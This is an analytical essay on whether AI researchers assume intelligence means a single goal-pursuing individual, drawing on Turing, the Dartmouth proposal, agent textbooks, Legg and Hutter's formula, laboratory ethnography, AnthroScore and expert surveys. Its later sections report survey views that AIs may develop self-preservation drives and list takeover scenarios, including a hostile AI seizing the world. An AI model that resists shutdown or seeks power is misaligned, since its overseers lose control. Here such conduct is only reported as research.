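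Chai and Railton's case for agency doesn't require a single agent either. They point out that companies pursue goals without having a unified self, and that developers now often build agents from several components, or have several specialised agents work together.

The human example can also re-enter through the tasks agents are built to do. Chai and Railton describe a humanoid robot that keeps a household supplied with food. It has to open the fridge, move jars and read the dates on packets, all of which manufacturers designed for human hands and eyes. Office jobs are also designed around people. An employer hires one person, gives her one login and one manager, and expects her to remember in March what a client asked for in January. The employer keeps this work with one person partly because each new employee takes time to train and nobody can copy her knowledge to a colleague. A developer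 who wants to sell a replacement for her will find it easiest to build one system with a lasting memory and responsibility for the whole job.

Customers will pay to have existing jobs done, so a developer who builds agents to do them isn't showing bias. An engineer who had never met a human would build the same product if she saw the same orders. But commercial demand isn't fully independent of the human example, because those jobs were designed for human workers. The advantage of single agents may therefore not last if the jobs are redesigned. When car makers automated welding, they rebuilt the line around robot arms, which are fixed to the floor and do one thing, rather than putting humanoid robots where the welders had stood. If employers reorganise office work as thoroughly, they may want something closer to the pool.

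## What definitions, textbooks and laboratory studies show

Researchers could have had good reasons to build agents and still have built them out of habit. Their papers and textbooks record the reasons they gave, and a few anthropologists and insiders have described how AI laboratories actually worked.

Researchers usually publish the reasons they expect to persuade readers, which may not be the reasons that moved them. They also can't cite an assumption they haven't noticed. A researcher's statement that she copied the human case is good evidence that the human example influenced her design. A technical reason tells us less about the design's origin, because she might have thought of it after choosing the design. The most informative papers compare the human approach with another and explain the choice.

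### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, now called the Turing test. His stated reason was that defining "machine" and "think" by ordinary usage would amount to taking an opinion poll, and he wanted a question in clearer words.

In a doctoral thesis, Goncalves (2020) traces Turing's imitation game to his controversy with the physicist Douglas Hartree, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and Turing asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge in one of his sample questions. Turing may therefore have compared machines with people partly because his opponents did.

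Turing also saw that the comparison might be unfair, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it needn't trouble us if a machine can play the game well. A machine that fails could still be intelligent, so the game gives no reason to expect intelligent machines to resemble people.

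The human example had more influence on how Turing proposed to build such a machine. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, and estimated that 60 people working at that rate might finish the work in 50 years. He suggested instead writing a much shorter program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, an idea he took from human development but adopted to save labour.

Turing's child machine would learn partly from rewards and punishments. He thought these carried too little information to teach it on their own, so he also wanted it to obey orders in a symbolic language, such as an order to do its homework. A machine like this serves its teacher's aims and needs no goals of its own, but it is still a single pupil. Turing proposed to test one machine at a time, even though he had written in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report, that an isolated man develops no intellectual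 power and that the search for new techniques is the work of the human community as a whole.

Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund the workshop that gave the field its name. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They listed seven topics, none of them about agents or goals: automatic computers, language, networks of artificial neurons, the size of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity.

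The four organisers also wrote individual statements, giving different reasons for different approaches. Marvin Minsky came closest to describing an agent. He wrote that a machine that learns by trial and error, with some criterion of success, can learn "goal-seeking" behaviour. He wanted it to build a model of its environment and try out solutions there before acting. His reason was an engineering one, that a machine without useful abstractions would learn painfully slowly. John McCarthy, by contrast, planned to study language because the human mind apparently uses it to handle complicated matters.

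Nathaniel Rochester of IBM saw two reasonable ways to make a machine show originality. He could find out how the brain does it and copy that, or he could write a program to solve a class of problems that require originality. He expected either to succeed eventually. He had spent most of his effort on the brain, because he wanted to master all the relevant science before attacking such a hard problem. But his simulations of neurons had not produced a way to solve the problems, so he planned to try writing a program for a limited class of them next.

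A well-known definition of AI appears in a mailing list that the organisers added after the Dartmouth workshop. It describes the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. McCarthy and colleagues adopted this definition "for the present purpose", which was to decide who should receive documents. The definition uses human behaviour as the standard but does not specify whether the machine should have goals or be a single individual. McCarthy later recalled, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, that his interest in AI began at a 1948 symposium that compared the computer with the brain. The Dartmouth papers support the claim that AI researchers took ideas from humans, but those ideas were mostly about language and neurons.

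### The turn to agents

Agents became a central topic in the 1990s. In *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the new field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) noted that the concept had become important in both AI and mainstream computer science. They reported computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed other AI researchers.

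*Intelligent Agents* distinguishes a weak notion of agency from a strong one. Under the weak notion, an agent works without direct human control, communicates with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The paper's simple example is a process running on a UNIX computer, which has little in common with a person. Because the weak notion includes dealing with other agents as well as pursuing goals, researchers who adopted it were not picturing a solitary mind. Many of them came from distributed AI, which studied how several programs could solve problems together.

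The strong notion in *Intelligent Agents* is more human and describes agents in mental terms, such as belief, desire, intention and obligation. Researchers defended these terms as a convenience, because a programmer may find it easier to predict a complicated system by asking what it believes and wants than by following its code. Yoav Shoham, who proposed a style of programming built on such terms, gave the example of a light switch. We could describe the switch as a very cooperative agent that passes on current whenever it believes that we want it to. The description is consistent, but we learn nothing new from it because we already understand switches. On this view, a designer should use human terms only where they help.

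The human example still appeared in some teaching material. In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) arrange systems by autonomy, with simple machines at one end and people at the other. They class a thermostat as a simple, uninteresting agent whose "delegated goal" is to maintain the room's temperature. A student might conclude from this scale that AI becomes more autonomous as it becomes more like a person, although the slides also describe autonomy as adjustable, with a system able to hand decisions to a higher authority when this is beneficial.

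Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did the most to spread the idea of the agent with their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. They sort earlier definitions of AI by whether the aim is to think like a human, act like a human, think rationally or act rationally. They choose acting rationally and organise the whole subject around agents that do so. One reason is that rational action covers more than logical thought. Someone who touches a hot stove, for example, does better to pull her hand away at once than to reason about it. Another is that rationality has a clear mathematical standard, whereas human behaviour is adapted to one kind of environment.

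Like Moravec, Russell and Norvig compare AI with flight, noting that no aeronautics textbook sets out to build a machine that could fool a pigeon. They present the rational agent as an alternative to copying people. This counts against a simple version of the bias argument, in which researchers chose agents because they wanted machines to be like us. It counts less against Drexler, because authors who had dropped human psychology but kept his "mind-shaped slot" without noticing could have written the same chapter.

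Russell and Norvig treat the agent as a tool for analysing systems. They note that we could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after someone enters 2 + 2, but that this would hardly help us understand it. However, students who meet every method in AI as part of an agent may come to find agents natural. They would get this habit from the way the textbook organises its chapters, and could do so without ever picturing a human.

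### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, tried to define intelligence for any possible machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they measure it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
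- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every additional bit, so simple environments count for most.
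- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that collects the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one adds about 0.001 to its score. An agent that collects half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one adds 0.0625, 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise say that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess.

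The assumption of a single agent is in the history that π receives. At every step there is one observation, one reward and one action:

*o*₁*r*₁*a*₁*o*₂*r*₂*a*₂*o*₃*r*₃*a*₃ …

In Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, everything outside the agent belongs to the environment, μ, including other people and other machines. They also place culture there. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that culture is a large part of what makes humans intelligent, but in this formula it can only be something an individual copes with.

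A laboratory could still score the pool of separate systems by treating their combined output as one stream of actions. It could also include the chemists who run the pool. Either way, the formula would produce a single number that doesn't show whether the ability came from one mind or a dozen systems. The formula allows for collective intelligence, but it has no term for how the members of a group work together.

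Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence represents goals as reward. They concede that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without any objective, but argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This is a reason of convenience, because a tester needs something to measure. An agent doesn't have to want the reward to get a score. A translation program that ignores the reward would still get one, as would a program that acts at random. But the agent with the highest possible score, and so the most intelligent by this measure, is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

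Legg and Hutter say they started from humans. They collected ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and looked for common features. The most basic feature they found was that intelligence is a property of an individual who interacts with an external environment. They then added success at some goal and the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations. Psychologists who write such definitions usually want to compare one person with another, so it isn't surprising that they define intelligence as something a person has. Anthropologists or economists might have given Legg and Hutter a different list.

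Yet Legg and Hutter also claim that their measure is "in no way anthropocentric". The claim is largely fair for the weights, which depend on the length of programs and not on what people find difficult. Legg and Hutter even suspect that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. The claim is much less convincing for the formula's overall form, given where they say they found the individual and the goal.

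But Legg and Hutter write that their work began with AIXI, which Hutter had already developed, and that they derived the measure from his mathematics. They also note that the same arrangement of agent and environment appears in reinforcement learning, and under other names in control theory, the engineering of systems such as autopilots. The paper's argument starts from human definitions, but Legg and Hutter may have used the human case mainly to justify calling a formula they already had a measure of intelligence. They also had a reason to avoid imitating people, since an earlier version of the work, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, cites calls to replace the Turing test and other tests based on imitation.

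Some later critics have not questioned the agent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to using Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to justify the weights. Someone who accepts that objection could choose different weights and keep the same agent and environment.

| Document | Main reason given | Does it require goal pursuit? | Does it require a single agent? |
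|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Convenience, though the child machine follows the human example | No, a teacher can set the tasks | Yes, one machine takes the test |
| McCarthy and colleagues | The human example for some organisers, engineering for others | Only in parts | No |
| Wooldridge and Jennings | Convenience in describing and building software | Yes | No |
| Russell and Norvig | Convenience, because the standard is clear and general | Yes | No |
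| Legg and Hutter | The human example, then convenience | Yes, as reward | Yes, as one stream of actions |

Usefulness to customers is not the main reason given in any of these documents. That may only reflect the kind of document, since commercial reasons are more likely to appear in companies' product plans than in scientific papers.

### Individuals in definitions of AGI

Recent definitions of AGI emphasize usefulness more. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) classify these definitions by the choices behind them, such as whether an AGI needs a body and whether its abilities must be worth money. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition uses human jobs as the standard and requires autonomy, so a pool of systems that did the same work under close supervision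 might not count.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues separate two kinds of individualism. Ontological individualism treats intelligence as a property of an individual person or system. Methodological individualism means testing a person or system alone instead of among others. A laboratory could reject ontological individualism and still test one model at a time because this is cheaper. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that most AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) assess models working alone.

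Benchmarks could favour single agents even if none of their designers had the human example in mind. If a benchmark asks each candidate to plan a search for a cure, no system in a pool of separate systems will pass by itself, while a single artificial scientist may. This gives a company that wants a good score a reason to build the scientist. But a tester could equally well enter the whole pool as one candidate, so the bias would depend on whether the rules allow this.

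Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count Nick Bostrom among those who reject ontological individualism. He compares machine intelligence with the combined intellect of humanity as well as with individual people, and he treats firms and academic communities as ways of increasing intelligence. This complicates Drexler's criticism that everything in Bostrom's space of possible intelligences is a mind. Bostrom clearly hadn't overlooked collective intelligence, but both descriptions could be accurate, since he can consider a company intelligent and still expect the first superintelligence to be a single agent.

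The taxonomy deals with goals separately, under what its authors call the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. They object that intelligence might also include working out which goals are worth pursuing, and they imagine machines that could question the goals people give them. Such a machine would have more control over its goals than the artificial scientist does, so the objection doesn't challenge goal pursuit.

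One of their examples of the thesis comes from Russell, the textbook's co-author. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that humans are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and that AI researchers have defined machine intelligence in the same way from the beginning. He calls this the "standard model". This is better evidence for the origin claim than anything in the Dartmouth proposal, because a leading advocate of rational agents is saying that the definition has the same form for humans and machines. Russell considers the definition a mistake because a machine that pursues a badly chosen objective can do great harm, but he does not criticise it as an inaccurate guide to what AI will look like.

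*Unsocial Intelligence* classifies choices but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how common each one is. It also acknowledges a difficulty for any argument about influence, which is that it is hard to imagine how AI systems would differ if researchers had focused on collective intelligence, although it considers it plausible that the systems would be very different.

### Fieldwork among the builders

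An observer in a laboratory can notice assumptions that nobody there would think to write down. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did long fieldwork from the 1980s onward among people who built expert systems. These builders, called "knowledge engineers", typically interviewed a specialist such as a doctor and turned the answers into rules.

In the essays collected as *Studying Those Who Study Us*, Forsythe argued that the engineers treated knowledge as something inside one expert's head that an interviewer could extract. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the field, had described the job as mining jewels of knowledge from experts' heads one by one. An anthropologist would expect much of a doctor's knowledge to lie in what she does without thinking and in what she and her colleagues know together. For instance, a nurse may know which patients don't take their pills, and the doctor may know to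 ask the nurse.

Forsythe found a similar omission in how the engineers described their own jobs. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reports that they counted thinking about problems and writing programs as work, but tended to leave out the meetings, messages and upkeep that took up much of their day. She connected this with how they studied experts, whose work they also described without its social side. The resulting systems failed in situations that their rules didn't cover, which the engineers saw as a purely technical problem.

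Forsythe's fieldwork is some of the best evidence that an unexamined picture of human intelligence influenced what researchers built. They pictured an individual who knows things rather than one who pursues goals, and the resulting expert systems answered a question when given one and then stopped. The fieldwork therefore supports the claim that the human example biases researchers toward designing individuals, but it suggests that the example doesn't reliably lead them to design agents.

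Forsythe's observations have other explanations. Interviewing one expert is cheaper than interviewing five, and five experts may contradict each other. The tools also limited what engineers could record. Fox's *A Short Account of Knowledge Engineering* describes the ideal as representing knowledge explicitly in facts, rules and other symbolic structures. It is hard to write a rule for something that a team knows only collectively. In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay on an MIT course website, Roy criticises Forsythe for looking too narrowly at the engineers. He argues that any way of representing knowledge involves commitments that bias what people record. If so, engineers with a thoroughly social view of knowledge might have built much the same systems.

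To test this, Forsythe would have needed to find a laboratory with the same tools and budget but a different view of knowledge. Fieldwork can show that people in a laboratory share an assumption, and sometimes how it affects a decision, but it rarely provides that kind of comparison. She also studied a branch of AI whose methods have since gone out of favour, so her findings may not apply to people who train language models.

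Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the copier company Xerox, questioned the assumption that intelligent behaviour consists of making a plan and carrying it out. She filmed pairs of people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she explained that the system was designed on the assumption that users were following a plan, and was meant to infer their progress from what they did to the machine. It could not detect their conversation or puzzled looks. When an instruction reappeared, users couldn't always tell whether to repeat the step for the next page or correct a mistake. Suchman concluded that people use plans as loose guides. For example, a canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once in the water she responds to the current.

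Philip Agre, who trained as an AI researcher at MIT, described how hard it was to think outside the field's vocabulary. His colleagues used "planning" so broadly that it could describe almost any organised behaviour, which made it difficult even to state an alternative. This is first-hand testimony that a concept narrowed what one researcher could imagine, much like Alexander's remark that he had never thought of AI services when he read Bostrom. Agre and his colleague David Chapman then built Pengi (1987), a program that played a video game about a penguin and some hostile bees by responding to the situation from moment to moment, without constructing plans. But Pengi was still an agent that pursued goals in the ordinary sense, since it tried to kill the bees and keep the penguin alive.

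Both critics thought that AI researchers had misunderstood people. If they were right, the human template came from a theory about humans and not simply from observing them. Some of that theory had itself come from computers. *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, compared an organism's plans to computer programs. Miller and Galanter had both been on the mailing list of McCarthy and colleagues. An AI researcher who looked to psychology for a model of the human mind in the 1970s could therefore find one that psychologists had partly borrowed from AI.

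### Research that did not follow the template

AI researchers commonly worked on approaches that departed from the human template, which suggests that the template did not dominate the field. Most of these approaches departed from it only in part, though, keeping either the single agent or the pursuit of goals.

Expert systems were AI's main commercial product in the 1980s. MYCIN, an early expert system from Stanford, recommended antibiotics, and XCON worked out which components a customer's computer order required. Neither had goals beyond answering the question it was given, but people in the field still called such programs "agents". The abstract of a *Panel on Knowledge Engineering* (1989) calls knowledge engineering "the art of constructing intelligent agents", which it explains as writing complex programs that represent and reason with knowledge of the world. Counts of how often researchers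 write about agents should therefore take into account what they meant by the word.

Researchers in distributed AI still designed systems that pursue goals, but they divided the work among many parts instead of building a single individual. In Reid Smith's Contract Net (1980), a computer with a task announces it to other computers, which bid according to what they can do, and the first computer awards the contract to the best bidder. Smith borrowed this arrangement from human business, so he was following the human example when he chose many parts over one.

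In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky applied a similar idea to a single mind. He described a child building a tower of blocks through many small processes, in which one finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it in place. None of them understands towers. Minsky called these processes agents, although each does something too simple to need a mind. Minsky, one of AI's founders, had written about goal-seeking machines thirty years earlier. After studying human intelligence closely, he concluded that it has no single decision-maker at its centre.

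Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took insects as his model instead. In the 1980s he built robots from layers of simple behaviours. One layer kept a robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. The robots had no central planner, and Brooks argued that any purpose an observer saw in their movements came from the observer. They still partly fit the definition of goal-directed, since anyone could predict that they would steer around a chair. In 1993 his laboratory began building Cog, a robot with a human-like head, arms and torso, because he had come to think that human-like intelligence needs a human-like body and interaction with people. He stated this reason openly, so Cog is an example of deliberate anthropomorphic design rather than an unnoticed assumption.

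Douglas Engelbart departed furthest from the template of a single, goal-pursuing agent. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he proposed to make people better at solving complex problems by improving the whole system of person, language, tools, methods and training. The computer in this system had no goals and didn't need to be intelligent. His laboratory later developed the computer mouse and linked documents, and in 1968 he showed two people in different cities working on the same text. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues place him in a long tradition of thinking about collective intelligence.

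ARPA, a US defence research agency, paid for Engelbart's work and for much of early AI, so in his case at least, the main sponsor of AI research supported an alternative to agents. Many of his ideas then became part of ordinary computing, and hardly anyone now thinks of a shared document as AI. If people stop calling a design AI once it turns out to be a useful tool, AI textbooks will leave out some successful alternatives, and agents will seem to be a larger share of what researchers built than they were.

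## What researchers write and what they say in surveys

Computer scientists now post thousands of papers a month, too many for anyone to read as closely as a historian reads the Dartmouth proposal. Software can search the abstracts for language that describes machines as if they were people. Surveys are a more direct way to find out what researchers expect AI to be like.

### How AnthroScore works

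Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, measure anthropomorphism with pronouns. English speakers usually call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". The method hides the words that name a technology, such as "the model", and uses a language model called RoBERTa to estimate how likely each pronoun would be in the gap. In its simplest form, a sentence's score is

A = ln [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

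where P is the probability of each pronoun and ln is the natural logarithm. The full version also includes forms such as "him" and "its". A score of 0 means that a human pronoun is as likely as "it". At a score of 1, it is about 2.7 times as likely.

For the invented sentence "When a test fails, the model decides to try another protein", RoBERTa might give "he" a probability of 12%, "she" 6% and "it" 6% (these numbers are also invented). The ratio of "he" plus "she" to "it" is 18 to 6, or 3, so the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. For "We use the model to rank proteins", the probabilities might be 0.2%, 0.1% and 15%, which give a ratio of 0.02 and a score of −3.9. The average for a text containing both sentences would be −1.4.

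To check the scores, two members of the team read 400 sentences without seeing how they had scored, and marked whether each one implied that the technology could think, feel or act on its surroundings. On the 300 sentences they had picked at random, their agreement was only moderate at first (0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but rose to 0.87 after they discussed their differences. The sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. The average score in the random set was −3.28, which means "it" was about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun, so most researchers were not writing about their systems as people.

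The readers did not consider it anthropomorphic to say that a model learns patterns from data, because that is what such models are for, but "learn" is one of the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences.

### What has changed in research papers

Cheng and her co-authors scored about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and another 55,000 from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose members study language processing. Average scores rose in both collections, and papers on language models scored higher than others. But among the ten largest fields in the first collection, scores rose significantly only in machine learning. If researchers had come to think of AI in general as more human, we would expect scores to rise in more than one field.

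*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) counts the abstracts with at least one sentence that scores above 0, to make the results easier to interpret.

| Abstracts | Period | Share at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158,847 in computer science | January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Those on language models | January 2023 to December 2024 | Just over 40% | 48% |
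| 41,836 from the ACL | 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

We can't combine these figures into one trend. The ACL's share was 11% in 2022, and the share for computer science as a whole was 34% in January 2023, even though the earlier study found the highest scores in computational linguistics. The gap probably reflects differences in how the two collections were assembled or processed, so only the change within each collection is informative.

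Part of the rise in anthropomorphic language in computer science abstracts could come from the growing share of papers on language models. Suppose that 48% of abstracts on language models and 33% of all others contained an anthropomorphic sentence, and that neither figure changed. If papers on language models grew from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall share of abstracts with such a sentence would still rise from 34.5% to 39%. This growth can't explain the rise among language-model papers themselves, from just over 40% to 48%.

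Counting abstracts instead of averaging sentences also makes the result depend on abstract length. If every sentence had a 5% chance of scoring above 0, an abstract with five scored sentences would have a 23% chance of being counted, and one with eight would have a 34% chance. If abstracts grew longer over time, they would therefore appear to become more anthropomorphic.

### Wording and belief

Even if researchers do write about AI in more human terms, they may not believe that it will be a single agent with its own goals. Many of them now work on systems that hold conversations, and Ibrahim and Cheng found that "ask", "answer", "prompt" and "follow" were among the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences. In 2007, a researcher could hardly have asked a program for grammatical analysis to explain its answer. Today she can type that request into a language model, and "we asked the model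 to explain its answer" describes what she did, even if she regards the model as only a predictor of text. Among the ACL's papers, those on dialogue systems have one of the highest shares of anthropomorphic abstracts and those on syntax one of the lowest, as we would expect if researchers were describing what their systems do.

The same goes for systems that act. "The model decides to try another protein" naturally describes a program that chooses which protein to test next, whether the program is an artificial scientist or one part of the pool of separate systems.

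A sentence can also score high while denying that AI is like a person. One of Cheng and colleagues' examples is a news article's statement that large language models "don't actually think" and tend to make elementary mistakes. It presumably scores high because people make mistakes and make things up.

Scores also depend on the audience. News headlines scored higher than research abstracts, even when compared only with the abstracts of papers that the articles cited. Those headlines and abstracts describe the same research, so the difference must come from how journalists and researchers write. High-scoring sentences also tend to be shorter and more conversational, so researchers could raise their scores by writing more plainly, without changing their minds about AI.

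The choice of words to hide is a more serious problem for the bias argument. The main list in the 2024 study is "algorithm", "system", "model", "approach", "network", "software", "architecture" and "framework". It doesn't include "agent", so a sentence such as "the agents bargain over the last delivery" would not have counted unless it also contained a word on the list. Papers on multi-agent systems had some of the lowest scores, but those scores mostly reflect how the papers describe their algorithms and frameworks. They are therefore weak evidence that researchers can study agents without thinking of them as people.

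AnthroScore also can't distinguish being an individual from pursuing goals, because "he" and "she" suggest a person, who does both. An ant colony and a chess program that searches for the move most likely to win both pursue goals, but most people would call either one "it". A group of AIs would usually be "they", which the method leaves out because English speakers use it for both people and things. A researcher who expected a society of agents could therefore get the same score as one who expected no agents.

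Ibrahim and Cheng think wording matters because language shapes how people think. Cheng and her earlier co-authors add that people stop noticing a metaphor once they have heard it often enough. This is plausible, and people often attribute human traits to machines without meaning to. But some of the research Ibrahim and Cheng cite for the effect of wording concerns health messages and political campaigns, and its findings may not apply to an engineer who has spent a year with a system and can test it.

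The rise in anthropomorphic wording is therefore weak evidence of bias, because we would expect it with or without bias. Suppose someone thinks the rise was 90% likely if researchers increasingly assume that AI will be like a person, and 80% likely if they don't, because systems can now converse and act. If she starts at even odds, the rise increases her probability that they do from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. She would learn more from a rise in human terms in papers about programs whose abilities had hardly changed, such as spelling checkers, because new abilities could not explain it.

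### Five assumptions behind the words

Ibrahim and Cheng regard wording as the most visible part of a larger habit. They identify five assumptions in research on language models, and for each they describe where it has been useful and what researchers could try instead.

| Stage | Assumption | Where it has been useful | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best | Having models reason step by step in words | Reasoning in the model's internal numbers |
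| Alignment | Models should reason about human values | Training on people's judgments of answers | Detailed rules for each role a model plays |
| Evaluation | Tests for people suit models | Using existing exams | Tests designed around the ways models fail |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour has human-like intentions | Naming problems such as deception | Treating the behaviour as role-play |
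| Use | People should deal with models as they deal with each other | Chat interfaces that are easy to use | Structured forms for requests |

These assumptions don't include the idea that AI must be a single individual. The fourth involves goal pursuit most clearly. Researchers who find that a model makes false statements when it has an incentive may conclude that it intends to deceive. Ibrahim and Cheng prefer an account by Murray Shanahan and others, in which the model plays whatever role the text suggests. On this account, a model could play a swindler in one conversation and an honest clerk in the next without having a lasting goal of deceiving people.

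The second assumption can also lead developers toward something like a person. Ibrahim and Cheng quote text that the AI company Anthropic used to shape the character of its model Claude. In it, the model describes its own deep commitment to being good. They worry that such training also produces unwanted human-like behaviour, such as expressions of empathy that make the model's answers worse. But Anthropic gave Claude a character on purpose and published an account of it, so this is closer to what Sarma and Hay call anthropomorphic design than to an unnoticed assumption.

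The evidence that these habits have drawbacks is strongest for training. Models solve complicated problems better when they write out their steps, and researchers have worked hard to improve this method. Ibrahim and Cheng describe an alternative in which the model takes its internal state directly as its next input, without first converting it into a word. They also cite a study in which example text made of random tokens improved performance as much as worked reasoning did. If that result holds, the written steps may help for reasons that have little to do with how people think. Developers still have a practical reason to prefer written steps, since people can read them and look for errors.

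Another of their examples is less convincing. Language models usually process text in pieces about the size of a word or part of a word, and Ibrahim and Cheng attribute this to human intuitions about language. They recommend bytes, the units in which computers store text, partly because models that use bytes handle spelling errors better. But common methods for choosing the larger pieces count which letters appear together most often, so an engineer who couldn't read the text might well choose the same pieces.

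Ibrahim and Cheng credit anthropomorphism with several major advances and acknowledge the argument that human cognition is "a proven template for intelligence". They think researchers rely on it too much and leave other approaches underexplored, but they don't want to abandon it. Their five cases show that other approaches exist and sometimes work. Because they chose the cases to make this point, we can't tell from them how often researchers overlook a better option.

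### Three surveys of researchers

In surveys, researchers can state their beliefs directly. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts about the risks of advanced AI. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers in AI safety and governance how an AI catastrophe would most likely happen. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field.

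| Survey | Who answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 111 people, about two thirds of them academics | About 10% of 1,090 |
| Clarke and colleagues | 75 safety and governance researchers | 56% of 135 |
| AAAI | 475 people, 67% in academia and 19% in companies | Not stated in the report's introduction |

Field's survey had a response rate of 10%, and people who already care about AI safety may have been more willing to answer, so the results could differ a good deal from the views of AI researchers in general. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the last third of the questionnaire.

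### Whether researchers expect AI to have goals

Field asked people to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of those who answered, 37% agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and the average rating for that statement was 3.06, almost exactly neutral. But 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.

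If nearly all researchers assumed that intelligence comes with goals, we would expect most of them to reject the statement about tools, and many didn't. But the statement is about AIs' *own* goals, so someone could agree with it and still expect the artificial scientist, as long as its owners chose its goal and it never developed others.

Field concludes that experts see AI as either a "controllable tool" or an "uncontrollable agent". People who expected tools also tended to think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. People who expected AIs to develop drives tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. These tendencies don't divide experts into two separate camps, since some of the correlations between linked beliefs are as low as 0.25, which means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation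 in another. The labels also combine the question of whether AI will be a tool or an agent with the question of whether people can control it. A researcher who expects controllable agents, as companies selling agents presumably do, fits neither view.

Respondents from industry gave the statement about tools an average of 3.50, academics 3.09 and safety researchers 2.57. This pattern would fit Drexler's criticism, which is aimed mainly at forecasters, but the groups were probably so small that the gap of 0.93 between industry and safety researchers could be due to chance. Every average that Field gives for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and the industry averages fit a group of 14.

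The results on familiarity with safety research are more useful. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew the idea well, 29% expected AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Reading about AI safety may lead people to expect agents, or people who already expect agents may be more likely to read about it. If the first explanation is right, the expectation comes at least partly from arguments, though critics would reply that AI safety writers had the human example in mind when they made those arguments.

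But arguments can't be the whole explanation. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, yet 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge. So at least 14% expected such drives without knowing much about the best-known argument for them, at least under that name. They may have worked out the argument themselves, learned it under another name, or assumed that an intelligent machine would want to survive because people and animals do. This is the survey's closest evidence that the human example influences researchers, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

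### Whether forecasters expect a single agent

Field's nine statements don't ask whether there will be one AI or many. Clarke and colleagues did distinguish the two, in a survey they ran in August 2020. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a sixth option for anything else:

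- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Several AIs learn by accident to seek influence, and humanity loses control.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

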